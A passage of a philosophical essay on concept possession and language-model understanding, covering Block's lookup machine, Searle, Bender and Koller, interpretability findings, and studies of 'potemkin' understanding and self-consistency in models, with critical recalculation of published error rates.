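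Peacocke, who proposed exact conditions for having a concept, allowed even in 1992 that people can have one without fully mastering it. That describes Burge's patient well, but it isn't obvious what Peter and Stephen have failed to master. Later, in "Implicit Conceptions, Understanding and Rationality" (1998) and *Truly Understood* (2008), Peacocke relied less on whether a person accepts particular inferences. He came to think that a person who grasps a concept tacitly knows what it takes for something to fall under it, but may be unable to state this knowledge or may state it wrongly. For example, people who can recognize chairs often define "chair" badly. Peter and Stephen might likewise have false theories about the rule for "every", which they know tacitly and follow whenever they say that every cup on the shelf is chipped.

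This is a better reply, because it allows that an expert can be wrong. But the ordinary rule for "every" and Peter's rule differ only when there are no Fs, so his remarks about cups don't show which rule he tacitly knows. If he also follows his theory without hesitation when there are no Fs, it is hard to say why we should think he tacitly knows the ordinary rule.

### A cluster of abilities

Williamson suggests that speakers can make up for unusual views on one point by being orthodox on others. One can extend this to the view that understanding a concept requires most of a cluster of abilities but no particular one. Hilary Putnam had proposed something similar for scientific concepts in "The Analytic and the Synthetic" (1962). Physicists once treated ½mv², half an object's mass times the square of its speed, as the definition of its kinetic energy. Einstein's theory of relativity implies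 that this formula is an approximation that holds only at speeds well below that of light. Physicists gave up the definition but were still talking about kinetic energy, because they kept enough of the other laws that involve it.

Peter and Stephen easily count as understanding "every" on this view. They reject "Every vixen is a vixen" and some closely related sentences, but they use the word normally almost everywhere else. Burge's patient also has most of the abilities connected with "arthritis", though fewer than his doctor has.

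The cluster view leaves open Fodor and LePore's question about which abilities belong to a concept, but it makes mistakes about this less serious. If someone wrongly includes the inference from lightning to thunder in the cluster for "lightning", a person who has never heard of thunder can still have most of the other abilities. The view also doesn't give a definite number of abilities that a person must have, which is tolerable if understanding comes in degrees.

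Words with small clusters are harder for the cluster view to handle. Someone who never inferred "The ball is red" from "The ball is red and round" would lack much of what understanding "and" involves. The philosopher Paolo Casalegno nevertheless argued that a person could understand a logical word and be unable to make its basic inferences. One might imagine someone with a brain injury who can't draw conclusions from sentences but can look at a picture and say correctly whether the ball is red and the cube is blue. Boghossian rejects such counterexamples, while Williamson defends them and stresses the uses of logical words outside inference. A supporter of the cluster view could say that this person partially understands "and". That would be much harder to say if the person had also lost the ability to describe pictures, because the cluster view allows someone to lack any one ability but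 not all of them.

### Telling dissent from error

Peter perfectly understands the question "Is every vixen a vixen?" but answers it wrongly. So no single wrong answer shows that someone lacks a concept, however obvious the right answer seems to the examiner. McGee thinks logicians trusted modus ponens too much because nearly all the examples they considered were simple conditionals. He recommends testing a general law on cases that are diverse as well as numerous, and the same advice applies to an examiner drawing a general conclusion about a pupil.

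Diverse cases also help to distinguish a reasoned dissenter from someone who is confused, because a dissenter's reason should affect other answers too. Peter's and Stephen's theories lead to these verdicts, assuming that nothing is a borderline case of a unicorn:

| Sentence | Peter | Stephen |
|---|---|---|
| Every vixen is a vixen | False | Neither true nor false |
| Every prime number is a prime number | True | True |
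| Every bald man is a bald man | True | Neither true nor false |
| Every unicorn is a unicorn | False | True |

Someone who was guessing or had misunderstood "every" would be unlikely to produce either column. Peter can also say what most people would answer and where he disagrees with them. If the examiner asks him to suppose that foxes exist after all, he will accept the sentence about vixens.

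Burge's patient has no theory to defend, so the examiner should look at how he applies a correction. Once he learns that arthritis affects only joints, he should be able to work out that he can't have it in his shin but might have it in his knee. If he only stopped saying that he had it in his thigh, he would have understood much less of what the doctor said.

A language model can write a fluent theory in support of almost any answer, so a good explanation that it gives after a wrong answer is weak evidence that the theory led to the answer. Asking related questions in separate conversations is a better test, because the model can't see its earlier answers and adjust the later ones to match. If the model denies "Every vixen is a vixen" on the grounds that there are no vixens, but elsewhere accepts "Every unicorn is a unicorn" and agrees that there are no unicorns, then it isn't consistently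 applying Peter's theory.

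## Could a system give the right answers without understanding?

Suppose a language model gives the right verdicts about "every", "fragile" and any other word an examiner tries, and its answers are consistent across separate conversations. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands these words. They may think that it produces its answers in the wrong way, that it has no contact with the things it talks about, or that nobody can hold it to what it says. More right answers wouldn't meet these objections, because none of them depends on the model getting answers wrong.

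### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies make sense. If a judge types "Is this vase fragile?", the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with that question and prints the second line. When the judge replies, it finds a stored conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. It continues this way until the hour is up.

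This machine would pass any one-hour test of conceptual competence. It would answer that an eggshell is fragile and that a fragile vase packed in foam will probably survive a fall, because its programmers thought of those questions. Block said the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

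Nobody could build Block's machine. If every word in a conversation left only ten sensible choices for the next, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who was attacking the idea that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for intelligent behaviour, because an imaginary machine is enough for his argument. But it matters to an examiner, because a real machine that can answer a wide range of new questions must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations.

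A smaller table could still cover the questions people ask most often. Language models can recite parts of their training text word for word, so the comparison with Block's machine has some basis. In a review of the debate, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner treated this similarity as the hypothesis to rule out. They found that the models' abilities undermine many traditional criticisms of neural networks, but that ruling it out still requires studying how models learn and work internally.

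### Right turns, wrong map

A real system can also give good answers when its internal organisation is poor. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, worked out the shortest route for each, and wrote the routes as lists of compass directions. They trained a model on 2.9 million of these lists to predict the next direction, without showing it a map. When they gave it pairs of places that weren't in its training data, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

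They then checked whether its routes fitted any single map. If two drivers reach the same intersection by different streets and are going to the same place, the same onward routes are open to both. A model with a coherent map would therefore allow both drivers the same onward routes. The model scored 0.10 on this test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers also trained models on other kinds of route. One set imitated changing traffic, and another consisted of random walks through the city. To test all the models, they replaced some of the turns a model chose with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a detour, and counted how many of the finished routes were valid:

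| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, half the turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 97% |

Replacing just one turn in a hundred cut the first model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew to best fit the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added such errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the map they drew from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

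An earlier check had missed the problem because it tested only whether the next turn was legal, which it nearly always was. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the weakness of such a check with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up.

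The taxi study supports Block less than is sometimes thought. His machine never makes a mistake, whereas the taxi model fails as soon as it meets detours. The researchers also found the model's incoherent map from its outputs alone. Their result is therefore a reason to use more varied tests, but it doesn't show that a system could pass every test and still be badly organised. The random-walk model comes closer to being such a system, since it handles detours well despite scoring only 0.50 for consistency, but a suitable test of its behaviour still exposed the fault.

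The same pattern appeared in general-purpose language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues alike when they allowed the same arrangements.

### The room and the octopus

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) argues that following a program, even a well-organised one, can't be enough for understanding. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in pieces of paper with Chinese characters on them, and the rulebook tells him which ones to pass back, based only on the characters' shapes. His answers read like a native speaker's to the people outside, but he is only following a program and still understands no Chinese.

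A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know which Chinese word means "hamburger". But this may show only that the man can't report what the system he is running understands. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Still, the man lacks something important. If a note in Chinese tells him that the vase beside him is fragile, he won't move it away from the edge of the table.

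Searle thought that giving the system a camera and arms wouldn't help it understand, because the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he didn't understand. He thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and that contact with the world doesn't supply them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think understanding requires contact with the things words refer to. In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented, "Cool idea, great job!" may be a good enough answer, because she reads sense into it. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to defend herself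 with some sticks, the octopus can't help. It has never come across a bear or a stick, and it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, because it knows words only by their connections with other words.

A current language model would give sensible advice about the bear, since it has learned from far more text than two people's telegrams. But Bender and Koller's main claim is that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text is about, and that claim doesn't depend on the bear example. It also doesn't cover the many models that developers now train on images as well as text.

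Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that what a word refers to determines its meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such accordion exists. They also know what a postage stamp is without having considered everything that could be one. A country might make its stamps out of glass or make them bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone could see at once that they could be used to buy stamps.

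Physics has a similar example in f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it can say very little about what forces ultimately are, but their thoughts about force aren't meaningless.

Text can reveal such relations because people used the concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. Some evidence comes from blind people. Trott reports in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that their judgements about which colours are alike often correlate well with sighted people's, though they vary more. Piantadosi and Hill also cite work in which models trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space and needed only a few examples to match it to real colours.

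They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, a part that some concepts have and others don't. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", much as people who didn't know that water is H₂O lacked part of the role of "water". This comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because people who knew no chemistry could still find water and drink it.

Relations among words also seem unable to settle some things. In a mirror image of our world, people would write the same books as we do, including the sentence that the heart is on the left, but by "left" they would mean what we call "right". A system that had read only the books couldn't know which world they described, though it could find out by looking at somebody's left hand. So Piantadosi and Hill's reply is very good for "prime number", good for "postage stamp", and incomplete for "left" and "red".

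Perhaps people can use a word to refer to something they have had no contact with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that people can talk about the Andromeda galaxy, or about the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community in which these names have a history. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that the words of a model trained on the community's texts may refer in much the same way. A model's "left" would then mean what ours does, because the model learned the word from our texts. This is plausible, but, like the deference of Burge's patient to his doctor, it leaves open how well the model understands the word.

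In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. They conclude that neither deference nor relations among concepts can give the models' outputs meaning. This argument is hard to use because someone who is unsure whether a model understands anything will probably be just as unsure whether it intends anything. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

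### Who answers for the claim?

A model might refer correctly to the vase on the shelf and still say false things about it, or contradict itself a minute later. Poibeau therefore turns from reference to assertion and commitment in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*. In Brandom's scorekeeping account, anyone who makes a claim becomes answerable for it.

*Asymmetric Communication* denies that language models can be answerable in this way. It argues that only people decide whether a model's output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, and that the output counts as a reason for something only if people treat it as one. To have a commitment, a speaker must belong to a group whose members assess and can sanction one another. Because this criterion concerns a speaker's position rather than its abilities, no behaviour could satisfy it, however capable the model. The paper leaves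 open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

The law has so far taken a similar view. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay.

In that case, the chatbot seems to have spoken on the airline's behalf, as an employee might. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this view doesn't settle who is responsible for what chatbots say, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* favors the view that chatbots only simulate assertion.

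Other inferentialists are more favourable. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that Brandom starts from the public norms for using words rather than from what goes on in speakers' minds. One can therefore apply his theory to a language model without deciding whether it has intentions. They see a social side to models in how developers train them. People rank a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that this program scores highly.

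This does make a model responsive to human norms, unlike a piece of rusting iron. But having its answers graded is very different from having to defend them. Arai and Tsugawa also reject a rival theory of meaning, partly because it would make the models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that conclusion, so this argument won't persuade them. Arai and Tsugawa admit that their interpretation has tensions, and they leave open whether models are sapient. Brandom uses that word for creatures that understand, as opposed to sentient ones that only feel and perceive.

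Ryan Simonelli defends the view that connections between sentences are enough for having a concept. In "Sapience without Sentience", he argues that training on text could in principle give a model mastery of any word's inferential role. If so, a system that had never seen or felt anything could understand what it said about colours. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that anyone who denies that models have even inferential meaning must hold that they memorised all the inferences they make. That is hard to believe for much the same reason that nobody could build Block's machine.

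Being answerable for claims is different from mastering inferences, and it isn't clear that understanding requires it. Nobody could challenge or sanction the last person alive after a plague, but she would still understand "fragile" and pack her cups accordingly. Brandom's supporters could say that she understands the word because she used to belong to a community. But all she has kept from that community is a set of abilities, and if a machine had the same abilities, it would be odd to deny that it understood just because it had acquired them differently. Answerability seems to me a better account of asserting something than of understanding it.

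Being answerable is partly an ability, since a person has to keep track of what they have said and withdraw it when they can no longer defend it. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for this ability in a short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad challenged the model with morally loaded words, and then with an invented research finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did "not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model is very little evidence, but it is evidence about something an examiner can test, unlike a speaker's position.

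### Looking inside

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, return to Block's question of how a system produces its answers. They draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained model performs. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different representations of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it is mentioned in English or another language, or shown in a picture. The pattern is strongest only when the bridge is in the input. To test whether the pattern affects the model's output, the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was. The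 model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The next kind is state-of-the-world understanding, which involves keeping track of how things are. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many of the opponent's discs. The training data included neither a board nor the rules. The researchers also left out all games that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in them.

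Li's team then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe's error rate fell as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers altered the model's internal record of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it uses the record.

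Principled understanding is the highest level, in which a model finds the rule behind many separate facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13 (126 − 113). At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right.

Inside, they found that it had come to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To add a and b, it makes both rotations and then scores every possible answer c by how close c comes to the place where it ends up:

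score of c = the sum, over several values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer, 13, scores 1 for every k. If the model used only k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998, so the model could barely separate it from 13. If it used only k = 28, the score for 14 would fall to 0.01, but 17 would score 0.998. The model adds up the scores for five values of k, and no wrong answer scores high on all five.

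These findings show that language models can do more than look things up. They don't show how a model produced a particular answer, because a model can contain the right mechanism and still use a worse one. Beckmann and Queloz also report that models run many mechanisms of widely varying quality at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the sum ends in 5. Research on logical arguments found a mechanism that handles logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content often outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises.

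The adding model gives the best reason to think that looking inside a model can sometimes settle a case that its behaviour leaves open. It got nearly all its training sums right both before and after it learned the rule, so an examiner who could ask only those sums would have noticed no difference. The researchers could see the difference by disabling parts of the model. Examiners of large language models are often in a similar position to the examiner limited to training sums, because they can't be sure which of their questions were in the training text.

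Evidence from inside a model can also mislead. In the taxi study, a probe correctly identified the current intersection from the model's internal activity 91% of the time, although the model had no coherent map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes can make such a model look sounder than it is.

Li's team trained one Othello model on random games and another on championship games. The championship model's choice of move depended on squares all over the board, which Beckmann and Queloz count as a hallmark of understanding. But when Vafa and colleagues tested the same two models with detours, the championship model failed immediately, while the model trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly. When the evidence conflicts like this, I would trust the detours, because they show whether a model can still use what it has learned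 when the game takes an unusual turn.

Philosophers who think that understanding requires brains, or a position in a community, will accept everything that researchers find inside a model without changing their view. Leighton notes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that most people in the dispute about whether models speak agree on what the models do but disagree on how to interpret it. For everyone else, the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Nanda's team could recognise the rotations as addition by comparing them with the exact mathematical rule for it, but nobody has written down such a rule for "fragile".

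## Do models that can define a concept also apply it?

Unlike "fragile", many concepts have short, exact definitions. Language models can usually recite these definitions but don't always apply them. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it did so correctly. But the lines it then wrote to follow the scheme didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether they rhymed, it correctly said no.

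Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no human would give this combination of answers. They call such an error a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. They use the idea to explain why an exam that works for people might not work for a model.

### Keystones

Mancoridis and colleagues start with X, the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept. For "haiku", X includes every possible poem. An interpretation of the concept is a function that gives each piece of text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't:

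f: X → {0, 1}

One interpretation of a concept, f*, is correct. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, has an incorrect interpretation.

No examiner could check every poem, but people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Physics teachers, for example, have built tests called concept inventories around their students' usual mistakes. If F is the set of interpretations that people might have, a keystone is a smallest set of questions S that meets this condition:

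if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose that people only ever interpret "fragile" in one of the first three ways in this table, where 1 means that the thing counts as fragile:

| Interpretation | Eggshell | Vase packed in foam | Sandcastle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Made of glass or china | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Will break if I drop it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
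| Something people often call fragile | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eggshell and the vase in foam then form a keystone, because each exposes one of the two human misunderstandings. A person who gets both right must have the correct interpretation. A model with the interpretation in the last row would also get both right but would be wrong about the sandcastle. Mancoridis and colleagues would say this model has potemkin understanding and call its answer about the sandcastle a potemkin.

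Kripke's point about finite evidence is therefore a practical problem for testing models. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for models if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways that people can. This condition is stricter than necessary, because keystones would also work if models were prone to only some human misunderstandings, or to new ones that the questions happened to expose. But nobody has a list of the ways models misunderstand concepts, so the researchers looked for potemkins directly.

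### Thirty-two concepts

The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; nine concepts from game theory, such as the Nash equilibrium; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

The researchers treated a correct definition as initial evidence that a model understood a concept, then used three tasks to test whether it could apply the concept. In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as a passage about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became an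 instance or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing section of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. The published rates are 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

These figures are not all on the same scale. Someone who classified examples by tossing a coin would get half of them right, so the researchers adjusted the classification rate for guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give the general formula:

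corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With the correction for chance, guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. The potemkin rate is 1 minus the corrected score, which equals the error rate divided by (1 − chance). When chance is ½, the potemkin rate is twice the error rate. The models classified 72.5% of the examples correctly, which gives a corrected score of (0.725 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45 and a potemkin rate of 0.55.

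| Task | Published rate | Doubled? | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | Yes | About 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | No | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | No | 40% |

The researchers doubled only the classification error rate, because random guessing would classify half the examples correctly. Guessing would rarely succeed at generation or editing, so those rates need no correction, and halving them would understate the models' failures by half. The classification rate of 0.55 means that models misclassified about 28% of examples, which is slightly closer to guessing than to perfect accuracy.

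Results also varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to generate an example from game theory, while Claude 3.5 never failed to generate an example of a bias. Game theory supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

### Is a correct definition a keystone?

People can also recite definitions that they can't use. Ryle describes a boy who can recite the rules of chess but can't make the moves, and most teachers have met similar students. If a person can define a concept correctly and still misunderstand it, a definition isn't a keystone, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it may be failing in a way that people also do.

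Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They agree that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing the student understands it. So they tried longer keystones, made up of a definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed these could answer ten more questions correctly. Lengthening the keystone helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall at random, will do so only 35% of the time.

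Stating a definition is a different task for models from recognizing a correct one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models could tell when someone had used a term in the wrong context. When the context was right, they couldn't reliably judge whether a definition was correct, and they sometimes rejected correct definitions.

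A more serious weakness of the 2025 experiment is that no people took the test. Some of the tasks are hard. One asks for a three-by-three game with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Many people who can define Pareto optimality would need several attempts, and someone who understands it perfectly well could fail by repeating a number. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of errors that people who understand the concept wouldn't make. But they chose these examples to make that point, so the examples can't show what share of all the errors are of this kind.

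Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. To test whether models could classify biases, the researchers took 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed each of two biases, and the majority's judgment became the correct answer. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and says little about herself. Well-informed people could easily disagree about whether he shows naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act from selfish motives. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the examples of biases but only 9% of those from game theory, where anyone can check the answers by calculation. A model that reasons well but doesn't always share the psychologists' opinions would produce these results.

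This doubt doesn't apply to the games that models generated and edited, because a computer program checked them. Models did badly on those tasks too, so they often misapplied concepts they could define. The experiment can't show whether they did so more often than people who can give the same definitions.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found an even wider gap. A Llama model from Meta recognized what characters in a story were thinking 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use this knowledge to answer questions about behaviour and make judgements. Other models had narrower gaps, the smallest being 21 percentage points, and the researchers found ways to partly close them.

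### Writing and judging

Before anyone called such errors potemkins, researchers had noticed that models could produce answers they couldn't judge correctly. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT, which answered 15 for 7 + 8 and then labelled "7 + 8 = 15" false. The researchers asked models for answers and then asked the same models to check them. A model that marked every answer correct would have scored perfectly on this test, so the researchers also had models write wrong answers on purpose or choose between two options in random order. GPT-4's answers and checks agreed 76% of the time on average, ranging from 52% to 95% across tasks.

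*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared language models with people. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both beat people at writing answers but did worse at picking the right answer from a list. When GPT-4 had to choose the best summary of an article, it was right every time if the alternatives were far off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well on the easy and the hard choices.

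Newer models have a similar weakness. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, gave nine reasoning models solutions to mathematics problems that reached the right answer through bad reasoning, such as circular arguments or steps in a jumbled order. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself, but GPT-5 caught only 52% of the flawed solutions, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83%. Models often solved the problem themselves and then approved a solution because its answer matched theirs. One solution used a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the answer that a boy had 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

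Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people on easier problems of the same kind. These participants solved 81% of the problems and graded 75% of the flawed solutions correctly, a much smaller gap than for most of the models. But they did little better than guessing when a solution left out an essential step, and all the models did poorly on these solutions too, so this failure is not peculiar to models.

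Models are sometimes better at judging answers than at producing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found this when it compared judging cases one at a time with listing all the acceptable ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 for judging. On one type of task, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower for listing than for judging, and Claude scored 0.08 lower. An examiner therefore can't infer either ability from the other.

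### Models that contradict themselves

A model might misapply a concept because it has a wrong but stable interpretation, or because it has no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each of their 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. They called a mismatch between the two answers incoherence. The published average is 0.22, which is again double the raw rate, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time.

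GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.5's published score of 1.04 on game theory means that it contradicted itself 52% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

These contradictions are hard to fit into the theory of keystones, because an interpretation gives each piece of text a single value. If a model writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one, it isn't clear which interpretation the model has. GPT-4o's failed poem poses a different problem. The model correctly judged that its lines didn't rhyme, so its classification matched the correct interpretation. Its only mistake was in writing the lines, and the definition of an interpretation doesn't cover writing.

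Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a more general check that needs no answer key. They gave models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write and answer five more questions about the same concept, then write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then graded the answers, and the researchers counted how often it rejected an answer it had meant to be right or accepted one it had meant to be wrong. They report a rate of 0.62 and call it a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

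They argue that every mismatch reveals a mistake, because if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong. The model may also accept a wrong answer that it had offered as correct, so there may be more mistakes than mismatches.

That argument works for the actual share of mismatches, but 0.62 is twice that share. The models' grades failed to match in 31% of cases, so at least 31% of cases contained a mistake. The argument doesn't support a lower bound of 62%. Each case also involves at least two steps, writing an answer and grading it. If only one step went wrong in each mismatch, models made mistakes in about 16% of steps.

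A mistake also doesn't always show that a model misunderstands the concept. The model was told to pass an answer only if all the reasoning in it was correct, so one careless sentence in an explanation was enough to produce a mismatch. The two checks also rank the models very differently. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself less than 5% of the time about its own examples but 43% of the time when grading answers. Claude 3.5's rates were about 30% and 18%, and the 18% was the best result in the grading check. The grading check depends on spotting subtle errors, so it may measure careful marking as much as understanding.

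### Coherently wrong

Suppose a model treats 5, 8 and 5 syllables as the correct pattern for a haiku, so it writes haikus in that pattern and later labels them correct. It will pass any check that only compares its answers with each other, because the check doesn't use the correct pattern. Agreement between two answers therefore doesn't show that either is right, although a contradiction would show that at least one is wrong. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2% of the time about its own examples, but by the researchers' labels it misclassified about 24% of the examples they gave it and got 52% of its edits wrong.

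Consistency and accuracy can still improve together. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B on its own answers that it had later confirmed. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and both its answers and its checks became more accurate, although the researchers never told it which answers were right. This works when the answers a model confirms are correct more often than the rest, so it wouldn't help the model with the haikus.

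Mancoridis and Hitzig investigated whether more consistent models are safer to use. They ran 12 checks on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering 491 concepts. In one check, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is right, adds "None of the above", and then answers the new question. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose "None of the above" 77% of the time. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so its score corrected for guessing is (0.77 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.71. On a yes-or-no question, 77% would give a corrected score of 0.54.

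This correction accounts for guessing but not for a bias towards answering no. In another check, a model names an example of a concept, lists some of the example's attributes, and then judges whether the example has them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said yes 39% of the time when it had tried to list only true attributes, and never when it had deliberately included a false one. A model that said no to nearly everything would score about the same. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that researchers need better ways to distinguish a bias towards yes from real consistency, and the same is true of a bias towards no.

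They then turned to 215 mistakes in medical advice that doctors had confirmed. In one, a model treated a heart patient's chest tightness mainly as anxiety and didn't tell the patient clearly enough when to call for help. For 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, the researchers related how often the model repeated such mistakes to its accuracy A on medical exam questions and its corrected consistency C:

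log-odds of repeating a mistake = constant − 1.732 A + 1.116 C

If two models have the same exam accuracy but consistencies of 0.7 and 0.5, the formula gives the more consistent model 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

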